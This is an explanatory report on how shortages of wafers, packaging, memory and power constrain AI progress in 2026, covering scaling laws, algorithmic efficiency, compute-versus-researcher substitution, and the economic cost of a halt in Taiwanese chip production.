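In 2026, logic wafers became scarce too, as AI chips moved to 3 nanometres and demand kept growing. In July, an analyst on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) asked whether demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below exceeded supply by more than 30 to 50%. C.C. Wei, the chairman and chief executive, declined to give a number but called the shortfall "a very big gap". In October, Wei said the gap was still large, according to UDN's *台積：獲利能力沒上限 AI供需缺口仍大將全力擴產* (2026).

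AI agents add to the demand for wafers because their sandboxes run on CPUs, which are made on the same advanced nodes as accelerators. Wei said that TSMC was working with customers to divide wafers between the two types of chip. TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment to 3 nanometres and building new fabs, but these will take time. UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) reports that TSMC expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027, but that its latest 3-nanometre fab will not begin volume production until the first half of 2028.

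Packaging capacity is short again too. In July, Wei described TSMC's as "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". This is probably partly because packages are getting bigger. A wafer fits at most 14 packages of 5.5 times the reticle area, but at most five of the packages TSMC plans for 2028, which are 14 times the reticle area and could each hold 20 HBM stacks. The same number of packages will therefore need far more CoWoS wafers. Intel offers a rival technology, EMIB, which replaces the large interposer with small silicon bridges inside the substrate. Wei welcomed the competition because every chip that Intel packages still needs logic wafers, which TSMC sells. According to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026), TSMC's finance chief was promising sufficient CoWoS capacity by October but did not say that the shortage was over.

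Memory remains scarce. Nvidia's Rubin chips use HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and it expected the shortage to last through 2027. In August, Nvidia described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and expected prices to rise further in 2027.

Less prominent parts are also in short supply:

- **Substrates:** on its November earnings call, Nvidia listed them with wafers and advanced packaging as parts it was trying to get more of, according to IT Masters Mag's *Nvidia Q3 2027*. It has added Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics as suppliers.
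- **Test machines:** Wei said that some customers' products now need so much testing that TSMC has had to spend more on testers.
- **Power chips:** these use old process nodes, such as 90 nanometres, that have spare capacity in most other uses. TSMC reported a shortage because AI data centres need so many of them.

The optical links between racks could also come to depend on TSMC. It has just started producing COUPE, which combines optical and electronic circuits in one package. Wei expects COUPE to become fairly important within a few years as data centres try to save power.

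It is hard to say which of these steps is the slowest. Memory is the best candidate, because its price has risen most and Nvidia has committed so much money to securing it. Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in the spring of 2026 to $279 billion in the summer and $390 billion in the autumn, and memory contracts accounted for most of the latest increase. But prices are a poor guide to the shortage of wafers, because TSMC avoids sudden increases and has to divide its wafers among customers in other ways. Wei told analysts that TSMC's customers could not survive the fourfold or fivefold rises he joked about wanting. Nvidia and TSMC both benefit when investors believe that demand exceeds supply, although Nvidia is very unlikely to have signed contracts worth $390 billion just to give that impression.

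### Why suppliers expand cautiously

TSMC is expanding to meet strong demand, but it has reasons not to build as fast as it can. It is building nearly 20 fabs and has raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion in January to $60–64 billion, about 35% of its expected revenue for the year.

The first is cost. Most of the money goes on machines, which the owner has to pay for whether or not the fab has orders. If a fab contains $20 billion of equipment written off over five years, that equipment costs the owner $4 billion a year even when the fab is idle.

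Long lead times make investing in new capacity riskier. According to TSMC, it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process technology, build the capacity and reach high-volume production. Building a fab for an existing process is quicker but still takes years, so TSMC has to decide on capacity for 2028 and beyond before it knows how much AI companies will be able to spend then. Its $100 billion expansion in Arizona, announced in July, has no fixed schedule, because the pace will depend on the market.

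TSMC's customers also have reason to ask for too much, because each hopes to win a larger share of the market and they cannot all succeed. Wei said, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth". TSMC therefore checks their forecasts against the progress of their data centres, including the locations and number of racks, to make sure its chips will not end up in storage.

In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading company eToro, warns that chipmakers would soon feel it if their biggest buyers slowed spending because of the cost of borrowing or because AI laboratories slowed the development of new models. A fall in demand has already hurt memory makers. When demand for phones and personal computers fell after the pandemic, DRAM prices collapsed, and all three companies lost money on memory in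 2023.

Expansion also depends on other suppliers. TSMC said on a call in July that it expected no bottleneck in getting the machines it needs, because it plans with their makers well in advance, but that the machines had become more expensive. Competition for EUV machines could increase, because memory makers use them too. An analyst on the call said that ASML had just announced more EUV capacity, but only for 2028.

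Large customers have begun to take over some of the risk of adding capacity. Epoch AI cites reports that some have offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, including their EUV machines. Nvidia has agreed to deals worth nearly $3 billion with the packaging company Amkor and to invest billions of dollars at Amkor's competitor SPIL, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Kinsus will expand the substrate capacity it reserves for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times its current size. A supplier with such a contract loses less if demand falls, so it can build earlier. Nvidia would bear the loss instead, and it expects to use $203 billion of its commitments in its next financial year.

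### Higher memory prices for everyone else

Memory makers use much of the same equipment for HBM and for the ordinary DRAM in phones, cars and games consoles, so making more of one leaves less capacity for the other. HBM also needs more silicon per gigabyte, so when the three companies move wafers to HBM, they lose more gigabytes of ordinary memory than they gain of HBM. AI servers also need large quantities of ordinary DRAM, which raises demand as supply falls.

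Phones, cars and consoles became more expensive in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The jump in memory prices in 2026 ended the long decline in the price of ordinary DRAM that Ma and Patterson had described. Memory makers have profited from the higher prices. Samsung forecast that its operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier, and Wei said he was jealous of a memory company's gross margin of 86%, compared with TSMC's 68%.

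Graphics cards for video games are also scarce. Early in 2026, Nvidia warned that supplies would be very tight for a couple of quarters. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns of constrained supply of gaming GPUs* gives two possible explanations, and both may be true. Nvidia may have moved some of its wafers at TSMC from gaming to data-centre chips, or memory makers may have preferred HBM to GDDR7, the memory that gaming cards use. Nvidia did not specify the cause.

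AI companies pay more too. Microsoft's investment forecast of $190 billion for its 2026 financial year included about $25 billion for higher component prices, and Meta raised its forecast for 2026 by $10 billion for the same reason, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's gross margin was 74.8% in the quarter that ended in October 2026, but it expects 71 to 72% in the next quarter because of memory costs. It plans to recover part of the decline by raising prices early in 2027.

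TSMC's revenue from smartphone chips fell by 4% in the second quarter of 2026, while its revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, grew by 20%. Wei blamed weakness in consumer markets on rising component prices and an uncertain economy, and said TSMC was planning cautiously for those markets. Lower phone sales could leave more wafers for AI chips, because the best phone processors use the same 3-nanometre node.

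## How far chips limit AI progress

A chip shortage slows AI progress only to the extent that better models need more computing power. Developers can also improve models with better algorithms and data, and they may run short of something else first, such as electricity. The evidence is hard to interpret because chips and algorithms have improved at the same time as spending has grown.

### Scaling laws

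The case that chips set the pace starts with scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model's loss falls as developers add parameters, text and compute. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes and found that the loss followed a smooth curve:

loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Here *C* is the training compute. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. These gains were small but predictable, so a developer could train a few small models and extend the curve to estimate the loss of a model too expensive to try.

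Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected part of this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). After training more than 400 models, they concluded that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. Parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, with about 20 tokens per parameter. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. By the formula in the pretraining section, both took between 5 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The paper's own scaling law is

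loss = *E* + *A*/*N*^0.34 + *B*/*D*^0.28

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of tokens, and *A* and *B* are constants. *E* is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. With ten times the compute, *N* and *D* can each grow about 3.2-fold, which shrinks the other two terms by about 30%. The next tenfold increase removes 30% of a smaller remainder, so each step lowers the loss by less than the one before.

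Scaling laws predict a model's loss but not what the model will be able to do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, gives examples in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, using log-perplexity, another name for the loss. On a sample of OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open problems in mathematics, which nobody could have predicted from the loss curve. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls scaling compute the key to AI progress because it has repeatedly produced abilities of this kind.

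### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 35% utilisation, a run of that size would take 200,000 H100s about 83 days.

Pilz and colleagues estimate that between 2019 and 2025, the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. The rest of the fivefold growth must come mainly from longer runs and fuller use of each system. This split is approximate because the estimates for overall growth and for supercomputers cover slightly different years and systems.

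| Source of growth | Factor per year |
|---|---|
| More chips in a system | 1.6 |
| Faster chips | 1.6 |
| Longer runs and fuller use (remainder) | about 2 |
| Total training compute | about 5 |

Longer training runs will soon stop contributing to growth in compute. If three-month runs doubled in length every year, within three years they would take two years, and each model would be out of date before it was finished. Future growth therefore has to come from the chips.

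Better chips account for only part of the growth in training compute. Chip performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years, according to Epoch AI, a gain of 32% a year. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much in 2022 as the P100 did in 2016, but it does 17 times as much computation per dollar. If training compute for the largest runs grows fivefold a year while each dollar buys 32% more computation, the cost of those runs rises 3.8-fold a year.

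Estimates of the yearly gain in performance per watt are similar. Pilz and colleagues found 34% for leading systems. Epoch AI gives roughly 40% for leading chips, but also a doubling time of 2.7 years, which implies 29%. Performance per watt and per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar spent on AI chips still requires about as much electricity as before.

The leading developers can increase their compute faster than the world's chip supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they started with 25% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, their share would be 40% after one year, 64% after two and all of it after three. In practice they would hit the limit earlier, because Google, Meta and others will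 not give up their chips.

Some evidence suggests that a chip shortage has already delayed larger models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI researcher who estimated that OpenAI had started the year with around 500,000 GPUs, and that a 10²⁷ FLOP training run would need at least 200,000 of them. Few companies would tie up so much of their capacity in one run. The article also attributes the pause to researchers finding more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

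### Demand for tokens

Serving customers competes with training for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips can generate from a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year.

The study estimated supply by assuming that all the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40% of the world's AI computing power, ran the open model Kimi K2.6. It calculated how long the arithmetic and the memory reads would take, then adjusted the results to match 111 speed tests on real systems. The chips in those tests reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth.

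Demand is harder to estimate. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If every output token comes with 25 input tokens, that is about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. Apple reportedly allows some of its engineers $300 of tokens a day, which would buy about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. At these rates, the approximately 14 million software engineers who use AI every day would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second.

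The table compares that range with supply. The last two columns show how long supply would last if both growth rates continued.

| Prompt length (for a 1,000-token answer) | Supply, output tokens per second | Shortage if demand starts at 4 billion | Shortage if demand starts at 200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | after 1.5 years | after 4.3 years |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | after 5 months | after 3.2 years |
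| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | immediately | after 10 months |

Coding agents use the longest prompts, so the shortage would affect them first. Epoch AI later estimated that capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. That growth would delay the shortage but not prevent it.

The tenfold figure is the weakest part of the argument. It comes from the total number of tokens processed at Google and across all providers, and nobody outside these companies knows how many of those tokens came from small models. A token from a small model takes much less chip time, so demand for chip time may be growing far more slowly than demand for tokens. The estimate also assumes prices stay the same. If demand outgrows supply, Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which would keep improving. Anthropic has already reduced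 usage limits at peak hours. The main effect on AI progress would be that using chips for research would cost companies more, because they could have sold the output of those chips instead.

### Getting the same result with less compute

The strongest evidence against chips as the limit is how quickly the compute needed for a given result has fallen. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. Since 2023 that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test at PhD level. That score cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025 and 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.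 This is a 750-fold drop, compared with about 47-fold at the average rate.

Cheaper chips explain little of the fall in the price of using AI models. If chips' performance per dollar improves 1.3-fold a year, the remaining fall of about tenfold a year would come from smaller models that match larger ones, shorter answers, better software and perhaps lower profit margins. Chips may explain more of the fall for agents, which depend more on memory, because memory has improved faster than arithmetic speed.

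The rate of price decline varies widely around the average. *The Price of Progress* lists earlier estimates of the yearly fall, from about threefold on one mathematics competition to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor* reports that the decline in Roodman's data slowed after two years from 66% a quarter to 32%, or from about 75-fold a year to less than fivefold. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that Epoch AI extrapolated the costs before 2023, which affects the comparison with other technologies but not the recent trend.

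The falling price of matching an old score also shows little about the cost of setting a new record. The small models that offer an ability cheaply usually come out after a larger model has reached it, and developers often train them on the larger model's answers.

Pretraining has become more efficient too. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain per year. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested how much of the later progress came from better training data. They trained models on different combinations of published recipes and public text corpora, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes 3.7 times. Multiplied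 together, these gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is slower than Ho and colleagues' estimate. But Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fifty-millionth of the compute used to train Grok 4, and public recipes leave out whatever the leading companies keep secret. Part of the gain from data also required chips, since accelerators now filter and rewrite much of the text.

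The size of companies' largest training runs is a poor guide to which of them has the best model. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took much less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on figures that Kaplan published for the company. That is less than a fifth of the compute used to train Grok 4, a weaker model from 2025.

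### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026, although scaling laws alone predict that it should fall more slowly as it nears its floor. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

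If the 2020 scaling law held for OpenAI's code, lowering the loss from 0.90 to 0.744 in a year would have taken roughly 45 times as much compute, far more than the usual fivefold growth. Unless the measurement is wrong, OpenAI must therefore have found better methods or data, made one exceptional jump in compute, or both.

Zvi Mowshowitz collects doubts about the measurement in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI has little held-out data of this kind. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can change the loss by itself. That change came in 2024, so it cannot explain a break in 2026. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 model on the same data with the same tokenizer and measured 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.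 This makes a quirk of OpenAI's models a less likely explanation.

The acceleration does not show that progress has become independent of chips. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. OpenAI has not published the training compute of the 13 models, which outsiders would need to separate the effect of automation from that of research and compute.

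Progress in the slow years before 2026 needed little improvement in pretraining, but it still needed chips, because reinforcement learning can use more chip-hours than pretraining does. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on an index of general ability that Anthropic uses internally, IT之家 reports. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the difference.

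### Can better researchers replace experiments?

Finding better algorithms also requires chips, because researchers do it by training models and comparing the results. These experiments account for most of AI companies' spending on research compute.

Since May 2024, volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, have tried to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on the same hardware. They have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold improvement without better chips. But the evaluation group METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Contributors had to run many of those ideas on a GPU to find out that they didn't work.

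If AI systems took over this research, a company could have millions of researchers but no more chips than before. How much faster it would progress depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and research compute as wages and the price of compute changed between 2014 and 2024.

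The two estimates contradict each other. When research compute was measured as total computation, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute was 2.58, so researchers could readily replace chips. When it was measured as the number of near-frontier-sized experiments it could support, the elasticity was −0.10, effectively zero. The results differ because frontier models grew so much. Companies had far more compute per researcher in 2024 than in 2014, but each frontier-sized experiment also needed far more compute.

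A standard formula shows how much is at stake. Let *K* be research compute, *L* research labour and *σ* the elasticity, and give both inputs equal weight:

output = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/*σ*

If labour grows a hundredfold and compute stays the same, research output grows about 35-fold with an elasticity of substitution between the two of 2.58, but does not grow with an elasticity of zero. The data cover too few companies and years to determine which value is closer to the truth.

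The dispute over how far chips limit AI progress is mainly about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Muon, an optimiser that came out of the NanoGPT speedrun, was later used in modified form to train Moonshot AI's trillion-parameter model, Kimi K2. But small experiments can also mislead. The K2 Team's best data mixture at 1.5 billion parameters was the worst of three at 32 billion, and Foreman's team at Argonne saw three optimisers fail within 14 steps on an 80-billion-parameter model.

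AI may also get around the limit by using each experiment better. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal*, a set of eight open-ended AI research tasks. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments in every case. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

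This helps even if Whitfill and Wu's lower estimate is right. A lab that needs 2.3 times less compute for each finding can produce as many findings as if it had 2.3 times as many chips for experiments. Chips do not become less valuable, though, because each additional chip also produces 2.3 times as many findings. The eight tasks are also far smaller than frontier training, and a company still has to test a new method at close to full size before trusting it.

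Earlier results were less impressive. METR (2026) proposed measuring an AI agent's expenditure horizon, the budget up to which it improves something more cheaply than people do, counting labour, experiments and the cost of running the agent. The Decoder reports that six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend on the speedrun, had horizons between $0 and $3,300. The best, Opus 4.8, improved the record by about 1.5%. The two tests do not conflict, because Opus 5.5 is newer and the speedrun was already highly optimised.

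METR has also examined Anthropic from the inside. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in the same period, so one cannot tell from its record what would have happened with a fixed number of chips.

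### Electricity, sites, money and data

Pilz and colleagues expected the leading system in 2030 to need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, and the power to be the hardest of these to find.

Power has kept up so far. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Amazon's New Carlisle site has about 1.1 gigawatts. If this rate continued, a site would reach 9 gigawatts in late 2028, well ahead of Pilz and colleagues' projection. That is a large extrapolation, and the grid may not be able to support such growth.

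Electricity is cheap compared with the chips it runs. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, powering an H100 and its share of the server and network costs about 15 cents an hour, or 7% of a $2 rental price. AI companies can therefore afford to pay far more for power than most other users, and waiting for a grid connection is a bigger problem than the price. They can also spread most work other than pretraining over several sites. Over several years, chip supply is probably harder to expand than power supply, because a new fab takes longer to build than a data centre, but power can still limit a company in any one year.

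Financial limits on AI are closely tied to chips because most AI spending pays for them. The largest cloud companies will invest about $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027 if their spending stays on trend, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch AI expected their capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, after which they would need to borrow, sell shares or use savings. Epoch AI's August 2026 case study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle, though it could become one later. American investment in AI data centres and equipment reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share, and three more doublings would take it above 11%.

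Data may be the first limit on pretraining. If the number of tokens should grow with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues found, then a fivefold increase in compute each year requires 2.2 times as much text each year. At that rate, the K2 Team's 22 trillion tokens would need to grow to about 550 trillion after four years. Developers can fill part of the gap with synthetic text and reinforcement learning, but both rely on inference, so a shortage of data increases demand for chips.

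### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea can win because it suits the hardware and software available at the time, even if it is no better than its rivals. If so, researchers might have found different algorithms with different chips, and chips and algorithms can't be treated as separate sources of progress.

Hooker's main example is deep neural networks. Researchers had worked out the essential methods by the end of the 1980s, but the computers of the time ran them badly, and most of the field pursued other approaches. Neural networks took off around 2012, when researchers began training them on GPUs designed for video games. Hooker cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 CPU cores to learn to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

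GPUs also favor transformers over the recurrent networks they replaced. Recurrent networks process text one word at a time, which leaves most of a GPU idle, while a transformer can process all the words of a training text at once. Chips affect smaller design choices too. DeepSeek designed a number format that was more accurate than standard 8-bit numbers but dropped it because the H800 chip converted it too slowly.

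The claim is hard to test, because nobody can observe which ideas would have succeeded on other chips. Chips also adapt to algorithms, though slowly. Nvidia added tensor cores once neural networks had become important, and chipmakers are now designing processors for decode. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI+HW 2035* that AI methods change within months and hardware over years, so designers optimise future chips for current models. A radically different kind of model would have to compete on chips built for transformers, and might look worse than it is.

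Chen and colleagues want designers to develop models and chips together, with a target of making training and inference 1,000 times more efficient within ten years, which means doubling efficiency every year. At the recent rate of 29 to 40% a year, chips alone would improve efficiency 13- to 29-fold, so better models and software would have to supply the remaining 35- to 80-fold gain.

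## Why concentrated chip manufacturing has strategic value

If AI progress depends on chips, a government that can cut off the supply can hold back everyone who needs them. Analysts call a supply-chain step that gives someone this power a chokepoint. The argument that chipmaking is one starts with AI's need for leading chips at every stage, from data generation to inference. TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, mostly in Taiwan, while three companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and one makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. A new supplier would need years and a lot of unwritten know-how, so whoever controls one of these steps can slow everyone else.

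### How strong the chokepoint is

AI depends on leading chips because the alternatives cost much more. Developers can generate synthetic text on GPUs from 2020, and DeepSeek pretrained a strong model on the weakened H800. But a developer needs many of Huawei's Ascend chips to match one GB300 in frontier training, and every extra chip needs power, network links and data centre space.

TSMC's lead is largest at the newest process nodes. It makes more than 90% of leading-edge chips, and Samsung and Intel are the only other companies that make them, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’* (2026). Nearly all of TSMC's 2-nanometre chips come from Taiwan. A Bloomberg Economics report, republished by Insurance Journal (2026), puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at 62%. That lower figure measures capacity on the island in 2024 rather than one company's output, and it probably counts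 more nodes as advanced.

Two of the three HBM makers are South Korean, so a crisis in Korea could stop the production of AI chips too. Taiwan and South Korea together supply 62% of net trade in AI computing hardware, according to International Monetary Fund figures in IANS's *AI boom splits world economy into winners, losers* (2026). If TSMC's fabs stopped, deliveries of new AI chips would end within months. A halt at ASML would take longer to reduce supply. Foundries could keep producing with the EUV machines they have, as long as they could get spare parts, but they could not expand for long.

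Samsung and Intel are only partial alternatives. If TSMC makes 90% of leading chips, the other two would have to increase their output about tenfold to replace it. Both already own EUV machines, so equipment is not their main obstacle. A foundry raises its yield by finding and fixing many small causes of defects, and much of what it learns stays in its production data and its engineers' experience. In *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, dismisses a South Korean competitor's plan to catch up within ten years as "totally a pipe dream", since the company had the same goal 20 years ago. Wei has an interest in saying this, but Intel's own chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said in the same week that Intel would keep outsourcing advanced chips to TSMC. Samsung makes only about a third of its own mobile processors, according to Bloomberg. Intel is a more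 serious rival in packaging, where TSMC's shortage gives Intel a chance to win customers.

Even TSMC expands abroad slowly. It announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, using a process its engineers already knew.

A company that controls a step in chip production is not free to exploit it. TSMC avoids sudden price increases, and it depends on Dutch machines, American design software and Korean memory. Governments have more power because they can forbid sales or demand that their own companies come first. *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) describes an exercise in which European officials imagined losing half of Taiwan's chip exports and thought their economies could cope. Delegates representing Taipei and Washington then told them that the United States would get all the remaining chips, because Taiwan relies on US military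 support.

### A year without chips from Taiwan

Suppose Taiwan's fabs and packaging plants stop for a year. The chips already in data centres keep running, so existing AI services can continue, but the world's stock of AI chips stops growing. Its computing power has recently grown 2.5- to 3-fold a year. If the stock is 1 when the halt begins, it would normally reach 2.5 to 3 a year later. Without new chips it is still 1, which is 33 to 40% of the trend. For any length of halt,

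share of trend = *g*^(−*t*)

where *g* is the yearly growth factor and *t* is the length of the halt in years.

| Length of halt | Share of trend at 2.5-fold growth | Share of trend at 3-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 80% | 76% |
| 6 months | 63% | 58% |
| 12 months | 40% | 33% |
| 18 months | 25% | 19% |

This leaves out chips that customers have bought but not yet installed. If installation takes three months, about 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were not yet in use. A halt starting then would have let the number in use rise from 16 million to 20 million by the end of 2026, which is 42 to 50% of the 40 to 48 million expected on trend.

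The calculation also leaves out production elsewhere. Huawei has a separate manufacturing chain, but its output is small. TSMC's Arizona fab could keep making wafers, but TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so few of those wafers could become AI chips.

Deliveries would also not resume until well after the crisis ended. According to estimates in Bloomberg's report, fabs left idle by a blockade could need months to restart exports, and an advanced wafer then spends three months or more in production. A six-month blockade could therefore interrupt supply for close to a year.

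Installed chips would stay useful throughout. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically comes 3.9 years after the chip's release. Better algorithms would make up for some of the lost growth, although researchers would have fewer chips for experiments than planned.

A halt in chip production would favor companies that already own many chips. Suppose one developer has 2 million H100-equivalents and plans to reach 4 million within a year, while another has 500,000 and has ordered enough to reach 3 million. The smaller developer expected to grow from a quarter of its rival's computing power to three quarters, but the halt leaves it at a quarter. Chip owners could also charge more to rent out their chips. The halt would preserve most of the American lead over other countries, since American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, though China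 could narrow the gap a little if its own fabs kept working.

Taiwan's chip production could halt even without an invasion, because the island lies in an earthquake zone and imports most of its energy. Pat Gelsinger, Intel's former chief executive, has warned that an interruption to that energy supply could devastate the world economy. Taiwan's economy ministry rejected the warning and said the supply chain is resilient, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026).

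### What a crisis would cost the world economy

Bloomberg Economics and the Institute for Economics and Peace, which publishes through Vision of Humanity, have estimated the damage. The second row comes from Leonard's June 2026 article, which gives newer Bloomberg figures but not the assumptions behind them.

| Estimate | Scenario | Loss of world output in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, February 2026 | war between the US and China | 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion |
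| Bloomberg, June 2026 | war between the US and China | more than 8% |
| Bloomberg, February 2026 | year-long blockade | 5.3% |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | full-scale conflict | $10 trillion |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | blockade | 2.8%, or $2.7 trillion |

In Bloomberg's February model, losing Taiwan's chips cuts the world's supply of the most advanced logic chips by 62% and of less advanced ones by 31%. The model assumes that factories using chips cut their output in line with the shortage, because they cannot ship a car or phone that is missing even one chip. In the blockade scenario, production of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls by 60%, and production of cars and home electronics by 30%.

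In the war scenario, China also stops exporting its own chips, trade between the United States and China ends, American allies and China impose 50% tariffs on each other, fighting closes ports, and financial markets react about as badly as they did to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Output of advanced electronics outside China falls by 75%. Bloomberg thinks a few months of fighting are more plausible than a year, but it models a year to keep its scenarios comparable. It considers both war and a total blockade unlikely. Of its five scenarios, it considers a further rise in tensions the most likely, which would cost the world economy 0.2%.

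The blockade figure is therefore the better guide to how much the world depends on Taiwanese chips, since Bloomberg attributes most of that loss to the chip shortage. The figure is also very uncertain. The Institute for Economics and Peace puts the world's loss at about half of Bloomberg's estimate, but expects a blockade to shrink Taiwan's economy by nearly 40%, compared with 12.5% in Bloomberg's model. Rhodium Group, a research firm, notes that crucial data on the chip supply chain are not public. If no factory could work around a missing chip and every industry that uses chips stopped, Bloomberg's estimate of the world's loss from a war would exceed 15%.

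The losses would vary by country. In the February model, a war costs the United States 6.6% of GDP, China 11% and South Korea 23%. In the June figures, Germany loses about 14%, roughly twice the share lost by the United States or China, because German manufacturers depend on both Taiwanese chips and Chinese rare earths.

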